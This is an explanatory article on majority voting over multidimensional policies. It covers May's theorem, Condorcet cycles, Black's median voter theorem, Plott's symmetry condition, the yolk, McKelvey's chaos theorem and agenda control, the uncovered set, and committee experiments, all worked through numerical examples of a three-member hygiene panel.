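# Combining conflicting preferences over multidimensional policies when majority voting is unstable

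## What does it mean to choose a policy by majority vote?

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda did much of the founding work in eighteenth-century France, and the economists Kenneth Arrow and Duncan Black gave the field its modern form in the mid-twentieth century. In practice, the theory applies to committees, legislatures, courts and electorates, which must choose a single policy even when their members disagree. Many of them do so by majority vote.

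Choosing a policy usually involves more than a yes-or-no decision. A city that regulates restaurant hygiene must decide how strict its standards are and how much to spend on inspectors, and people who agree about the standards may disagree about the spending. Each way policies can differ is called a dimension. Theorists represent the possible policies as points in a *policy space*, with one coordinate for each dimension, so that similar policies lie close together and a compromise lies between the positions it reconciles. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, traces the formal version of this idea to Black, who in 1948 represented the motions before a committee as a set of points.

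### Two options

Majority rule has its strongest case when there are only two options. Write a vote for the first option as +1, a vote for the second as −1 and an abstention as 0. Majority rule adds up the votes: the first option wins if the total is positive, the second wins if it is negative, and a total of zero is a tie. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

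- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if voters swap ballots with one another.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied, and some voters then move towards it while nobody else moves, that option wins.

The proof is short. Suppose 60 people vote for the first option and 50 for the second. If ten of the 60 abstained instead, the vote would be 50 to 50. Reversing every vote would then leave the totals unchanged, so the result must stay the same by anonymity but reverse by neutrality. Only a tie satisfies both. By positive responsiveness, restoring one of the ten votes breaks the tie in favour of the first option, and restoring the other nine cannot undo that. The same steps work for any majority, so the larger side always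 wins.

Each familiar alternative to majority rule breaks at least one of the theorem's conditions. A dictatorship violates anonymity, and so does a shareholders' meeting that weights votes by shares. A two-thirds requirement for changing the law violates neutrality, because it favours the existing law. Tie-breaking rules can also violate the conditions. Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that giving the chair a casting vote violates anonymity, and letting the status quo survive a tie violates neutrality. Violating a condition can be justified. For example, a jury that needs more than a bare majority to convict departs from neutrality on purpose, since the law presumes innocence.

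Majority voting ignores how much people care about the outcome. If everyone has the same amount at stake and is equally likely to favour either of two options, majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting their way, a result known as the Rae–Taylor theorem. But if some people have more at stake than others, total satisfaction is highest when each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, as the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* covers both results. Groups seldom have a trustworthy measure of anyone's stake, which is one reason equal votes remain the usual starting point.

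### Three or more options

The natural way to extend majority voting to more than two options is to compare them two at a time. One option *beats* another if more voters prefer it. An option that beats every other option is a *Condorcet winner*.

A Condorcet winner need not be the most popular first choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, worked out here for 100 voters: 34 rank x first, then y, then z; 33 rank y first, then z, then x; and 33 rank z first, then y, then x. If each voter names only a favourite, x wins with 34 votes. But in head-to-head votes, y beats x by 66 to 34 and z by 67 to 33, so y is the Condorcet winner, while x loses to both others. The 66 voters who prefer y to x are not the same group as the 67 who prefer y to z, so no single group can be called "the majority".

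May's argument extends to more than two options as long as there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats all the others. In *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019) adapted May's conditions to any number of options and added the condition that removing options the group did not choose must not change its choice. When a Condorcet winner exists and no voter is indifferent between any two options, the only rule that meets all these conditions is the one that picks the Condorcet winner. They also proved that no rule can meet essentially the same conditions if the range of cases is more than slightly wider.

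Those wider cases exist because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three councillors are considering three uses for one plot of land.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | library | pool | park |
| Eli | pool | park | library |
| Fay | park | library | pool |

Dana and Fay prefer the library to the pool, Dana and Eli prefer the pool to the park, and Eli and Fay prefer the park to the library. The library therefore loses to the park, even though it beats the pool and the pool beats the park. This is Condorcet's paradox, and the three options form a *majority cycle*. Each councillor's ranking is consistent. The inconsistency appears only when the rankings are combined, because a different majority decides each comparison.

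When majority preferences form a cycle, the outcome depends on the order of the votes. If the council first votes between the library and the pool, the library wins and then loses to the park. If it starts with the pool and the park, the pool wins and then loses to the library. If it starts with the library and the park, the park wins and then loses to the pool. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order can pick the result.

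The problem extends beyond majority voting. In 1951 Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can do all of the following: handle any rankings people might have, always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that pairwise majority voting fails only to always produce a consistent ranking.

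### Policies on a line

Arrow's theorem allows for every possible set of rankings. Real preferences are often more structured, and when policies differ along a single dimension, a modest amount of structure is enough to rule out cycles in majority voting.

Suppose a five-member school board is choosing an annual budget. Each member has an *ideal point*, the budget that member likes best. The five ideal points are 1, 3, 4, 8 and 10 million. Assume each member likes a budget less the further it is from their ideal point in either direction. Black called such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of how much a member likes each budget rises to one peak and then falls.

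The middle ideal point, 4, is a Condorcet winner. Against any larger budget, such as 6, the members at 1, 3 and 4 vote for 4 because the larger budget is further above their ideal points, and they are a majority of the five. Against any smaller budget, the members at 4, 8 and 10 vote for 4. The same argument works for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. The median voter and everyone on one side of the median form a majority, so the median ideal point beats every other option. This result is Black's median voter theorem.

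The winning budget is the median, 4, while the average is 5.2. If the member who wants 10 insisted on 100 instead, the average would rise to 23.2, but the winning budget would still be 4.

We get a stronger result by making the stronger assumption that preferences are *Euclidean*, meaning that each person always prefers the policy closer, in straight-line distance, to their ideal point. Overshooting by two million is then exactly as bad as undershooting by two million. In a vote between budgets of 2 and 7, members whose ideal budget is below the halfway point of 4.5 vote for 2 and those above it vote for 7, so 2 wins by three votes to two. Wherever the halfway point falls, the median member's side has the majority. The board therefore ranks all budgets exactly as its median member does, and since one person's ranking has no cycles, neither does the board's. Single-peaked preferences alone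 also rule out cycles, though the proof is a little longer.

If the member at 4 resigns, the four who remain want 1, 3, 8 and 10, and it takes three votes to change anything. No budget from 3 to 8 can lose, because any alternative attracts at most two votes. But none of these budgets beats the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. Together they form the board's *core*, the set of options that no winning coalition (a group large enough to carry a vote) would vote to replace. Under majority rule, the core is the set of unbeaten options. A group with an empty core is unstable because, whatever it chooses, some winning coalition would vote to replace it. Miller associates a large core with gridlock, since the same policy can survive even after preferences have shifted. Ideally the core is a single point, or at least small.

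Black's theorem does not apply to the three councillors and their plot of land. However we line up the library, the pool and the park, the one in the middle is some councillor's last choice. That councillor's preferences fall and then rise along the line instead of having a single peak. Budgets avoid this problem because everyone judges them by size. Under the theorem, voters can disagree about which option is best, but they must agree on how to line the options up.

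### Policies on a plane

The hygiene policy has two dimensions, so it needs a plane. Let the horizontal coordinate be the strictness of the standards, in points above the legal minimum, and the vertical coordinate the extra money for inspectors, in millions a year. A panel of three members, A, B and C, decides by majority vote. Their ideal points are:

- A = (0, 0): minimum standards and no extra money.
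- B = (6, 0): strict standards and no extra money.
- C = (2, 6): slightly stricter standards and a great deal of inspection.

All three members have Euclidean preferences, which means each votes for whichever of two policies is closer to their ideal point. The distance between a policy (x, y) and an ideal point (a, b) is √((x − a)² + (y − b)²). This formula makes the substantial but convenient starting assumption that one point of strictness matters as much to each member as one million in spending.

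Some policies can be improved for every member. At (6, 6), the city has the strictest standards and the biggest budget that any member wants. Moving to (4, 3) would bring the policy closer to all three ideal points, reducing the distance from 8.49 to 5 for A, from 6 to 3.61 for B, and from 4 to 3.61 for C. The policy (6, 6) is therefore *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that some other option is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. With Euclidean preferences, the policies that are not Pareto-dominated are those in the triangle with corners A, B and C, including its edges. From any point in the triangle, a move that helps one member hurts another, so the panel has to vote.

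Suppose the current policy is (4, 2) and somebody proposes (2, 3), which relaxes the standards and adds a million for inspectors.

| Member | Distance to current policy (4, 2) | Distance to proposal (2, 3) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | √20 ≈ 4.47 | √13 ≈ 3.61 | for |
| B | √8 ≈ 2.83 | √25 = 5 | against |
| C | √20 ≈ 4.47 | √9 = 3 | for |

The proposal passes by two votes to one. A wants no extra spending but still votes for an increase, because the looser standards more than make up for it. Voters routinely face this kind of trade-off when policies lie in a plane, but never when they lie on a line. Such trade-offs allow people who agree on very little to form coalitions.

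The vote can also be shown geometrically, using the line that crosses the segment between the two policies at its midpoint and at a right angle. Every point on that line is equally far from both policies, so members on the proposal's side vote for it and members on the other side vote against it. The line separates supporters from opponents, just as the halfway point between two budgets does. Here its equation is 2x − y = 3.5, with A and C on one side and B on the other.

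The median school board member was on the winning side of every such cut. Black hoped to build a general theory of politics on that result but never completed the generalization (Aldrich, *Duncan Black*, 2023). In a plane, the cuts can run in any direction, and there is generally no Condorcet winner when preferences are Euclidean (Osborne, *Models in Political Economy*, 2025).

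## Why is there usually no stable majority choice in two or more dimensions?

In one dimension, the median member's ideal point beats every other policy in a majority vote. No policy does this for the hygiene panel, whose members have ideal points at A = (0, 0), B = (6, 0) and C = (2, 6). Whatever policy the panel adopts, there is another that two of the three members would vote to replace it with.

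### A cycle on the panel

The table gives the distance from each member's ideal point to four policies.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| (4, 3) | 5.00 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| (3, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.08 |
| (3, −1.5) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 7.57 |

Suppose the current policy is (1, 1), which suits A. B and C both prefer (4, 3), so it passes two to one. A can then win B over by proposing (3, 0), which drops the extra spending that neither of them wants, and this also passes two to one. C can then propose (1, 1), which gives A much looser standards in return for spending one million on inspectors. A and C vote for it, returning the panel to the original policy.

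At each step, the member who lost the last vote breaks up the winning pair by offering one of its members a better deal. This cannot happen to the median budget on the school board, because the median member already has the budget they want and there is no other dimension in which to compensate them for moving away from it.

Besides cycling, the panel can end up with a policy that every member considers worse than the one it began with. The policy (3, −1.5) keeps the standards of (3, 0) but cuts 1.5 million from the existing inspection budget. All three members like it less than (3, 0), so it is Pareto-dominated, but A and B both prefer it to (4, 3). Starting from (3, 0), the panel can therefore vote for (1, 1), then for (4, 3), then for (3, −1.5), without anyone voting against their own preferences. This can happen because no vote compares the last policy with the first. If somebody proposed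 going back to (3, 0), the proposal would pass unanimously.

### The median in every direction

Black's theorem still applies along any straight line through the plane. If the panel could choose only among the policies on one line, each member's favourite would be the point on it closest to their ideal point, and the middle of the three favourites would beat every other policy on the line. A policy that beats every other policy in the plane must therefore be the median favourite on every line through it.

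The panel has no stable majority choice. The members want strictness of 0, 2 and 6, so any policy with a strictness other than 2 loses to the policy with the same spending and a strictness of 2. They want extra spending of 0, 0 and 6, so any policy with spending other than 0 loses in the same way. That leaves only (2, 0), which loses to (4, 2) because raising both strictness and spending brings the policy closer to what B and C want. B's distance falls from 4 to 2.83 and C's from 6 to 4.47.

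A more general test uses *median lines*, which have no more than half the ideal points on either side. With an odd number of voters, there is exactly one median line in each direction, and it runs through at least one ideal point. In 1972, Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich showed that a policy is unbeaten if and only if every median line passes through it. Feld, Grofman and Miller set out the geometry behind this result in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989).

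If some median line misses the current policy, fewer than half the voters are on the policy's side of that line, so a majority are on the line or beyond it. Moving the policy straight to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to all of them, so they vote for the move. If every median line passes through the current policy, no rival can defeat it. The median line perpendicular to the segment joining the current policy to a rival has fewer than half the voters on the rival's side. All the others are closer to the current policy, so they vote against the rival.

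On the panel, the line through A and B has C on one side and nobody on the other, so it is a median line. The lines through B and C and through A and C are median lines for the same reason. These three lines form a triangle and have no point in common, so every policy lies off at least one of them and therefore loses to some other policy. A policy inside the triangle lies off all three, so each pair of members would vote for some change, and the three pairs favor changes in different directions.

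Two majorities can never want to move policy in exactly opposite directions, because they share at least one member, who cannot want both moves. In two dimensions, instability arises because majorities want to move policy in directions at an angle to each other.

One median line that misses a policy is enough to show that the policy can lose. Showing that no such line exists is harder. Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019), in *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*, cite a proof that this task becomes computationally intractable as the number of dimensions grows, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

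### Plott's symmetry condition

In 1967, the economist Charles Plott gave the classic condition for a policy to be a stable majority choice. One voter's ideal point must lie at the policy, and the other voters must form pairs, with the two ideal points in each pair on a straight line through the policy and on opposite sides of it.

Consider a five-member panel with one member at (3, 2), a pair at (0, 0) and (6, 4), and another pair at (6, 0) and (0, 4). The point (3, 2) lies on the straight line between the members of each pair. Any move away from it takes the policy further from the central member and from at least one member of each pair, so at least three of the five vote against the move and it fails. The votes of each pair in effect cancel out, so the panel would rank all policies as the central member does, just as the school board ranks budgets as its median member does.

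With three members, the condition requires one ideal point to lie on the straight line between the other two. The hygiene panel does not meet this condition because C is far from the line between A and B.

Even a small change in one member's preferences can upset the balance. If the member of the five-member panel who wanted (6, 4) now wants (6, 5), one million more for inspectors, a proposal to replace (3, 2) with (2.8, 2.25) will pass by three votes to two. The proposal is slightly closer to what that member now wants (4.22 instead of 4.24), and it is also closer for the members at (0, 0) (3.59 instead of 3.61) and (0, 4) (3.30 instead of 3.61). It passes although the central member has not changed their mind. A shift of a thousand instead of a million would also allow an amendment to win, but the amendment would have to be smaller. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for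 q-rules*, illustrates this with a drawing of five voters in which a slight change in one voter's preferences empties the core.

Plott's theorem is broader than this version. It also covers non-Euclidean preferences, in which case the directions in which voters would like the policy to move must balance. Miller notes that Black and Newing had anticipated the result in 1951, and that the pairing is not strictly necessary if several voters share the central ideal point, since they can outweigh some imbalance among the rest.

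Having many voters does not by itself solve the problem. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended Plott's condition to a population so large that it forms a continuous spread of voters. A policy is then unbeaten only if, for every range of directions, as many voters want to move it in those directions as in the opposite ones.

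### How rare is an unbeaten policy?

With an odd number of voters and at least two dimensions, the arrangements of ideal points that leave some policy unbeaten have "measure zero", as Martin and colleagues put it. Such arrangements are possible, but if we drew each ideal point at random from a smooth distribution over the plane, the probability of getting one would be zero.

An exception can arise in two dimensions when the number of voters is even. Add a fourth member, D, to the hygiene panel, with an ideal point at (3, 2), inside the triangle formed by the other three. A proposal now needs three votes out of four. If the current policy is D's ideal point, D votes against every change, so a proposal needs the votes of A, B and C together. No move from inside their triangle suits all three, so (3, 2) is in the core. D's ideal point stays in the core even if all four members' ideal points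 shift slightly. This exception disappears in three dimensions, and in two dimensions the chance of a non-empty core falls rapidly towards zero as the number of voters grows.

Saari offers an intuition for these thresholds. To replace a policy, its opponents have to lure away some of its supporters, each of whom may need a different inducement, and more dimensions allow more inducements. As a rough guide, a core can survive small changes in preferences only if there are no more dimensions than supporters to lure away. With an odd number of voters, the losing side in the closest split is one vote short, so a robust core can exist only on a line. With an even number, the losing side is at least two votes short, so a robust core can also exist in a plane. The hygiene panel's cycle fits this account, since a single member changing sides decides each of its votes.

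### The yolk

Plott's condition classifies arrangements of voters as balanced or unbalanced, and nearly all are unbalanced. In 1984, John Ferejohn, Richard McKelvey and Edward Packel introduced a measure of how unbalanced a group is, which McKelvey later named the *yolk*. It is the smallest circle that touches every median line or, in three dimensions, the smallest ball that touches every median plane.

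For the hygiene panel, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle. Each median line either runs along a side of the triangle or enters it at a corner, with the other two members on opposite sides of the line. The lines through a corner all cut through the inscribed circle. The triangle's three sides just touch the circle, and no smaller circle could reach all three. Its radius is twice the triangle's area divided by the perimeter, 36 / 19.54 ≈ 1.84, and its centre is at about (2.56, 1.84).

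If some policy is unbeaten, all the median lines meet there and the yolk is a single point. Otherwise the yolk has a positive radius, which grows as the ideal points get further from balance. If C wanted (2, 0.1) instead of (2, 6), the three ideal points would lie almost on a line, and the yolk's radius would be only about 0.05. The panel would still have no Condorcet winner, but it would be close to having one.

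Martin and colleagues also interpret the radius of the yolk as a margin of error in a planner's knowledge of each person's ideal point. The planner replaces a policy only if the same winning coalition would support the change wherever its members' true ideal points lie within that margin. If the margin is small, every policy can still be replaced. The smallest margin at which some policy cannot be replaced equals the yolk's radius, and that policy is the yolk's centre. For the hygiene panel, the margin would have to be 1.84 units, which is large given that members' ideal points are six or seven units apart.

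### McKelvey's theorem

When the median lines do not all meet, every policy loses to some other. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if preferences are Euclidean and no policy is unbeaten, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. The group can therefore end up at an extreme policy, rather than only cycling among a few moderate ones.

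The yolk makes it possible to prove this in two steps, which Feld and colleagues and Miller both set out.

The first step is to show that some majority will always vote to move further from the centre. Three of the median lines touch the yolk and form a triangle around it, which on the hygiene panel is the triangle ABC. No point lies outside all three sides of a triangle, so for any current policy, at least one of the three lines has the policy and the centre of the yolk on the same side. The voters on that line or beyond it are a majority, and they all prefer a point just short of the policy's reflection in the line to the policy itself. The reflection is on the other side of the line from the centre, so it is further from the centre than the current policy.

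If the policy is a distance h from the line and the yolk has radius r, then by Pythagoras' theorem the reflection's squared distance from the centre exceeds the policy's by 4hr. We can always choose a line for which h is at least r, so each vote can increase the squared distance by almost 4r² or more. Repeated votes can therefore move the policy any distance from the centre. If r were zero, the reflection would be no further from the centre than the policy, and no majority would ever vote to move outwards.

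The second step brings the policy back to the chosen target. Suppose the votes have led to a policy that is more than 2r further from the centre than the target is. The whole yolk then lies on the target's side of the line that separates the two policies' supporters. The median line parallel to this line has to touch the yolk, so it also lies on the target's side. A majority of the voters lie on the median line or beyond it in the target's direction, so the target wins.

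The method is to move the policy outward until a majority would prefer the target, and then propose the target. This works between any two policies in either direction, so every pair of policies belongs to a majority cycle, and the entire plane forms a single cycle.

The hygiene panel needs only three votes to get from (4, 3) to (6, 6), even though all three members prefer (4, 3).

| Change | Votes for (distance before → after) | Vote against | New policy's distance from the yolk's centre |
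|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) to (3, −1.5) | A (5.00 → 3.35), B (3.61 → 3.35) | C (3.61 → 7.57) | 3.37 |
| (3, −1.5) to (8.4, 2.2) | B (3.35 → 3.26), C (7.57 → 7.44) | A (3.35 → 8.68) | 5.85 |
| (8.4, 2.2) to (6, 6) | A (8.68 → 8.49), C (7.44 → 4.00) | B (3.26 → 6.00) | 5.40 |

The policy (4, 3) is 1.85 from the centre. The first two votes, each with the support of a different pair, move the policy outwards to a point so unattractive to A and C that they accept (6, 6) instead. The policy did not have to move as far out here as the general proof requires.

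McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result beyond circular indifference curves. Preferences need only vary continuously over the policies, provided that no two people's preferences coincide even in a small region. It is then generally possible to design an agenda that leads to "virtually any point", including Pareto-dominated ones. The theorem also covers some voting rules other than majority rule. Cohen, in *Cyclic sets in multidimensional voting models*, reached a similar result by a similar method for generalized quadratic preferences, another broad family, and had finished the first version of the paper before seeing McKelvey's.

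### Jumps and gradual change

The path from (4, 3) to (6, 6) includes large jumps. In the second vote alone, strictness rises from 3 to 8.4, well beyond what any member wants. A group that changed its policy only in small steps could not follow this path, and a different theorem covers that case.

Schofield (1978), in *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games*, studied continuous paths, along which the policy changes gradually and some majority supports each change. Suppose A and B are moving the hygiene policy towards the line between their ideal points. Until it reaches the line, they can agree on a direction. After that, any move takes it farther from at least one of their ideal points, so their coalition breaks up. McKelvey's path gets past the line by jumping over it while A and B still agree. In two dimensions, as Miller explains, gradual change essentially keeps the policy from leaving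 the Pareto set, the policies that are not Pareto-dominated. For this panel, that set is the triangle, and (6, 6) is well outside it.

With more dimensions, majorities have more ways to move from one policy to another. According to *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (Schofield 1983), when the number of voters is odd, the core is almost always empty in two dimensions. In three dimensions, the policy space divides into a finite number of regions, and majority-supported paths connect any two points in the same region. In four or more dimensions, there is only one region. With an even number of voters, each of these thresholds is one dimension higher.

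McKelvey's and Schofield's theorems make different claims about two-dimensional policies, though people often combine them as "the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem". Under McKelvey's theorem, a series of votes can lead to any policy, but Schofield's theorem does not give the same result for a group that changes policy gradually.

Later work by Schofield, including *Structural Instability of the Core*, written with McKelvey, calculated how many dimensions it takes for the core to be almost always empty under various voting rules. *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model* (Banks 1995) showed that the proofs were wrong, and Saari then worked out the exact thresholds. For majority rule they are two dimensions with an odd number of voters and three with an even number, as Schofield had stated in 1983. The corrected thresholds differ from the original ones only for some rules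 that require very large majorities. The error does not affect McKelvey's theorem for Euclidean preferences, because the proof with the yolk does not use the faulty argument.

### What the theorems assume

McKelvey drew a striking conclusion from the theorem. An *agenda-setter*, a person who alone decides what the group votes on and in what order, could almost always obtain any outcome they liked. For this the cycle has to exist, but several other things have to be true as well. Feld and colleagues list them, and observe that McKelvey had recognized most of them:

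- The agenda-setter knows the preferences of every voter.
- Voters support any improvement, however slight. B's second vote on the way to (6, 6) rests on a gain of about 0.1 units.
- Voters are sincere, meaning that they vote for whichever of the two policies in front of them they prefer, without considering where the vote will lead.
- The agenda-setter may choose the order of the votes, and the current policy comes up first.
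- The agenda-setter may make as many proposals as necessary, and each may be as far from the last as necessary.

The order of voting matters a great deal. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo to the vote last, so any replacement must beat it directly. Under this rule, (6, 6) would face the status quo, (4, 3), in the final vote and lose by three votes to none.

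The agenda-setter's plan also depends on sincere voting. Suppose the agenda-setter has to announce the whole path to (6, 6) in advance. In the second vote, B slightly prefers (8.4, 2.2) to (3, −1.5). But B can see that (8.4, 2.2) would lose the next vote to (6, 6), which B likes much less, while (3, −1.5) would beat (6, 6). So B votes to keep (3, −1.5). The plan still leaves the panel with a Pareto-dominated policy, but the agenda-setter does not get (6, 6).

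However, *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, pointed out that the reassuring results about strategic voters covered only one type of agenda. With the other types that parliamentary practice allows, the agenda has more influence over the outcome, even when everyone votes strategically.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda-setter who makes each proposal after seeing the results of previous votes, instead of announcing a list in advance. The voters look ahead, and the agenda-setter cannot make binding promises about future proposals. The agenda-setter still gets their favourite policy in every equilibrium, whatever the initial policy was, provided that preferences meet a condition the paper calls manipulability. This condition is typical when there are many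 possible policies, including when policies are points in a space. So agenda control depends less on the assumption of sincere voting than it seemed to in the 1980s, at least when one person controls all the proposals and can adapt them along the way.

Even when every assumption holds, McKelvey's theorem shows only which sequences of votes are possible. It does not describe which proposals people will make, or imply that a group without an agenda-setter will drift towards extreme policies. Many readers took it to mean more. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, recount how the slogan "anything can happen" took hold, and how some scholars concluded that a science of politics was impossible. But the proof also shows that a single vote can move the policy at most 2r further from the centre of the yolk. When the yolk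 is small, moving policy far from the centre therefore takes many votes, and somebody has to plan them.

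## How unstable are majority decisions in practice?

When the core is empty, a group can reach any policy through some sequence of majority votes, yet policies in real committees and legislatures rarely move far. Rules that settle the outcome, such as voting on one dimension at a time, explain some of this stability. But even with no rules beyond majority voting, some policies are much harder to reach and to keep in place than others.

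### How far a single vote can go

The proof of McKelvey's theorem showed that a single majority vote can move policy at most two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre, and that any policy loses to every rival more than two radii closer to the centre. The hygiene panel's yolk has a radius of 1.84, so a policy 10 units from the centre loses to every policy within about 6.3 units of the centre. This tendency to move inward weakens as policy approaches the yolk and disappears inside it.

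How tightly this constrains a group depends on the yolk's size relative to the distances between members. Researchers suspected early on that bigger groups would have smaller yolks, and Craig Tovey later proved that the expected radius approaches zero as the number of voters grows, provided they are scattered at random around a centre. In simulations by Miller and others, the radius with several hundred voters is about a quarter of its size in most small groups, and halving it in larger groups takes roughly four times as many voters. In a random scatter of 435 voters, the size of the US House of Representatives, majority rule works almost as if there were a Condorcet winner.

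Members of the actual House are not scattered at random. When Miller places 218 voters in one cluster and 217 in another, as in a closely divided two-party chamber, most median lines pass through a small area in the gap between the parties. But at least one runs along the inner edge of the larger party, with the whole smaller party on the other side. Because the yolk must touch every median line, it is much larger than for the random scatter, and it sits against the larger party instead of midway between the two. If one member changes sides, the yolk jumps across the gap. Adding voters therefore does much less to guarantee stability when they form two opposed blocs.

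### The uncovered set

Even with a limit on each vote, a long series of votes can move policy far. In 1980, Miller proposed a different kind of limit, based on which options are worth proposing.

Suppose the hygiene panel can choose among only four policies: (2, 0), (1, 1), (4, 3) and (3, 0). The results of the head-to-head votes are as follows.

| Policy | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 1), (4, 3) |
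| (1, 1) | (2, 0), (3, 0) | (4, 3) |
| (4, 3) | (2, 0), (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| (3, 0) | (4, 3) | (2, 0), (1, 1) |

One option *covers* another if it beats that option head-to-head and also beats everything that option beats. Here (1, 1) covers (2, 0) because it beats both (2, 0) and (3, 0), the only policy that (2, 0) beats. No policy covers any of the other three, so they form the *uncovered set*. Pareto-dominance could not have eliminated (2, 0), since B prefers it to (1, 1).

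Suppose two candidates each promise the panel one of these policies and want only to win. Both (2, 0) and (1, 1) beat (3, 0) and lose to (4, 3), and (1, 1) beats (2, 0). A sensible candidate therefore never promises (2, 0), because (1, 1) does at least as well whatever the rival promises. Someone drafting a motion has a similar reason to avoid (2, 0), because any policy on the list that could defeat (1, 1) could also defeat (2, 0).

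Equivalently, an uncovered option beats every other option either directly or through one intermediate option. The policy (3, 0) does not beat (1, 1) directly, but it beats (4, 3), which beats (1, 1). The policy (2, 0) needs three steps to reach (1, 1), through (3, 0) and then (4, 3).

Feld, Grofman and colleagues note in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* that most reasonable ways of building an agenda appear to lead into the uncovered set, whether voters are sincere or strategic. Miller had already proved this for strategic voters under the standard amendment procedure, where each winner faces the next proposal. The agenda-setter who takes the hygiene panel to (6, 6) avoids Miller's result only because the panel votes sincerely.

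Which options are uncovered depends on what else the group could choose. For example, if (6, 5) is added to the panel's list, (1, 1) no longer covers (2, 0). A and B prefer (2, 0) to (6, 5), but B and C prefer (6, 5) to (1, 1), so (2, 0) now beats an option that (1, 1) does not. This happens even though all three members prefer (4, 3) to (6, 5).

When every point in the plane is available, the uncovered set still exists. It includes no Pareto-dominated policies and consists of just the Condorcet winner if there is one. McKelvey proved in 1986 that it also lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. The policy at the centre loses only to policies within two radii of it, and those lose only to policies at most two radii further out. A policy more than four radii away cannot beat the central policy, either directly or through one intermediate policy, so it is covered.

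McKelvey's bound of four radii is 7.4 units for the hygiene panel. All three members' ideal points are within 4.2 units of the centre, so the bound excludes only policies that Pareto-dominance already excludes. The bound is loose, however. In the many arrangements of voters that Miller examined by computer, the edge of the uncovered set was usually 2 to 2.5 radii from the centre. For a large group with a small yolk, a set of that size is a tiny part of the policy space.

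### Committees in the laboratory

Legislators' true preferences are hard to observe, but an experimenter can create preferences by paying people according to the outcome. Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, gave each member of a five-person committee an ideal point in a plane and paid them more the closer the committee's final choice was to that point. Each member knew only their own payoffs. Members could say which proposals they preferred but could not reveal amounts of money or arrange side payments.

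The committee began at an unattractive policy near the edge of the plane. A member could propose a replacement, which took effect if a majority voted for it, and the process continued until a majority voted to stop. In one series of experiments, the members' ideal points gave the committee a core. In another, Fiorina and Plott moved one member's ideal point slightly so that no core existed.

Committees with a core chose policies close to it. Committees without one also chose policies in the middle of the plane, and their choices were only slightly more spread out. Fiorina and Plott compared the results with 16 theories of committee choice, drawn from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. The core predicted best where it existed, but none explained why choices also clustered in committees without a core. Fiorina and Plott wondered "whether some unidentified theory is waiting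 to be discovered and used".

Such results depend partly on procedure. Committees playing for high stakes behaved quite differently from those playing for low stakes. The rule for ending a session also mattered. Other researchers had stopped as soon as one motion had defeated five rivals. If Fiorina and Plott had done the same, 17 of their 40 committees with a core would have ended with a different policy, assuming members behaved the same way.

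The uncovered set was a natural candidate for the missing theory, but for years nobody could calculate it except in simple cases. McKelvey had suggested laying a fine grid over the plane and checking whether each point could beat every other in one or two steps. By the 2000s, ordinary computers could do this. Bianco, Kam and colleagues report in *The uncovered set and its applications* (2017) that 12 of the 15 committees without a core in Fiorina and Plott's experiments chose a policy in the uncovered set, and that another chose one just outside it. According to Grofman and Godfrey's *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making* (2014), about 90 per cent of outcomes across nearly a dozen classic experiments fell inside the uncovered set.

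A high success rate is less impressive if the target is large. *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008) reports new experiments that varied the target's size and position. Members of the five-person committees worked at computers and could send each other anonymous messages. The 35-member groups worked on paper, with little or no communication, and their ideal points formed two clusters, like parties.

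| Group | Sessions | Outcome in the uncovered set | In it or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, large uncovered set | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 members, small uncovered set | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 members, first cluster larger | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 members, second cluster larger | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence, because the uncovered set there took up 64 per cent of the Pareto set. The second row is stronger evidence, because the uncovered set was only 18 per cent of the Pareto set but contained 61 per cent of the outcomes. In the large groups it contained fewer than half, though outcomes shifted with it when a few members moved from one cluster to the other. Overall, 65 of the 103 sessions ended inside the uncovered set, and 78 ended in it or very close to it. This shows a real tendency towards the set, but both shares are well below the 90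 per cent in the older experiments. Policies inside the set were also unstable, because majorities could still replace one with another.

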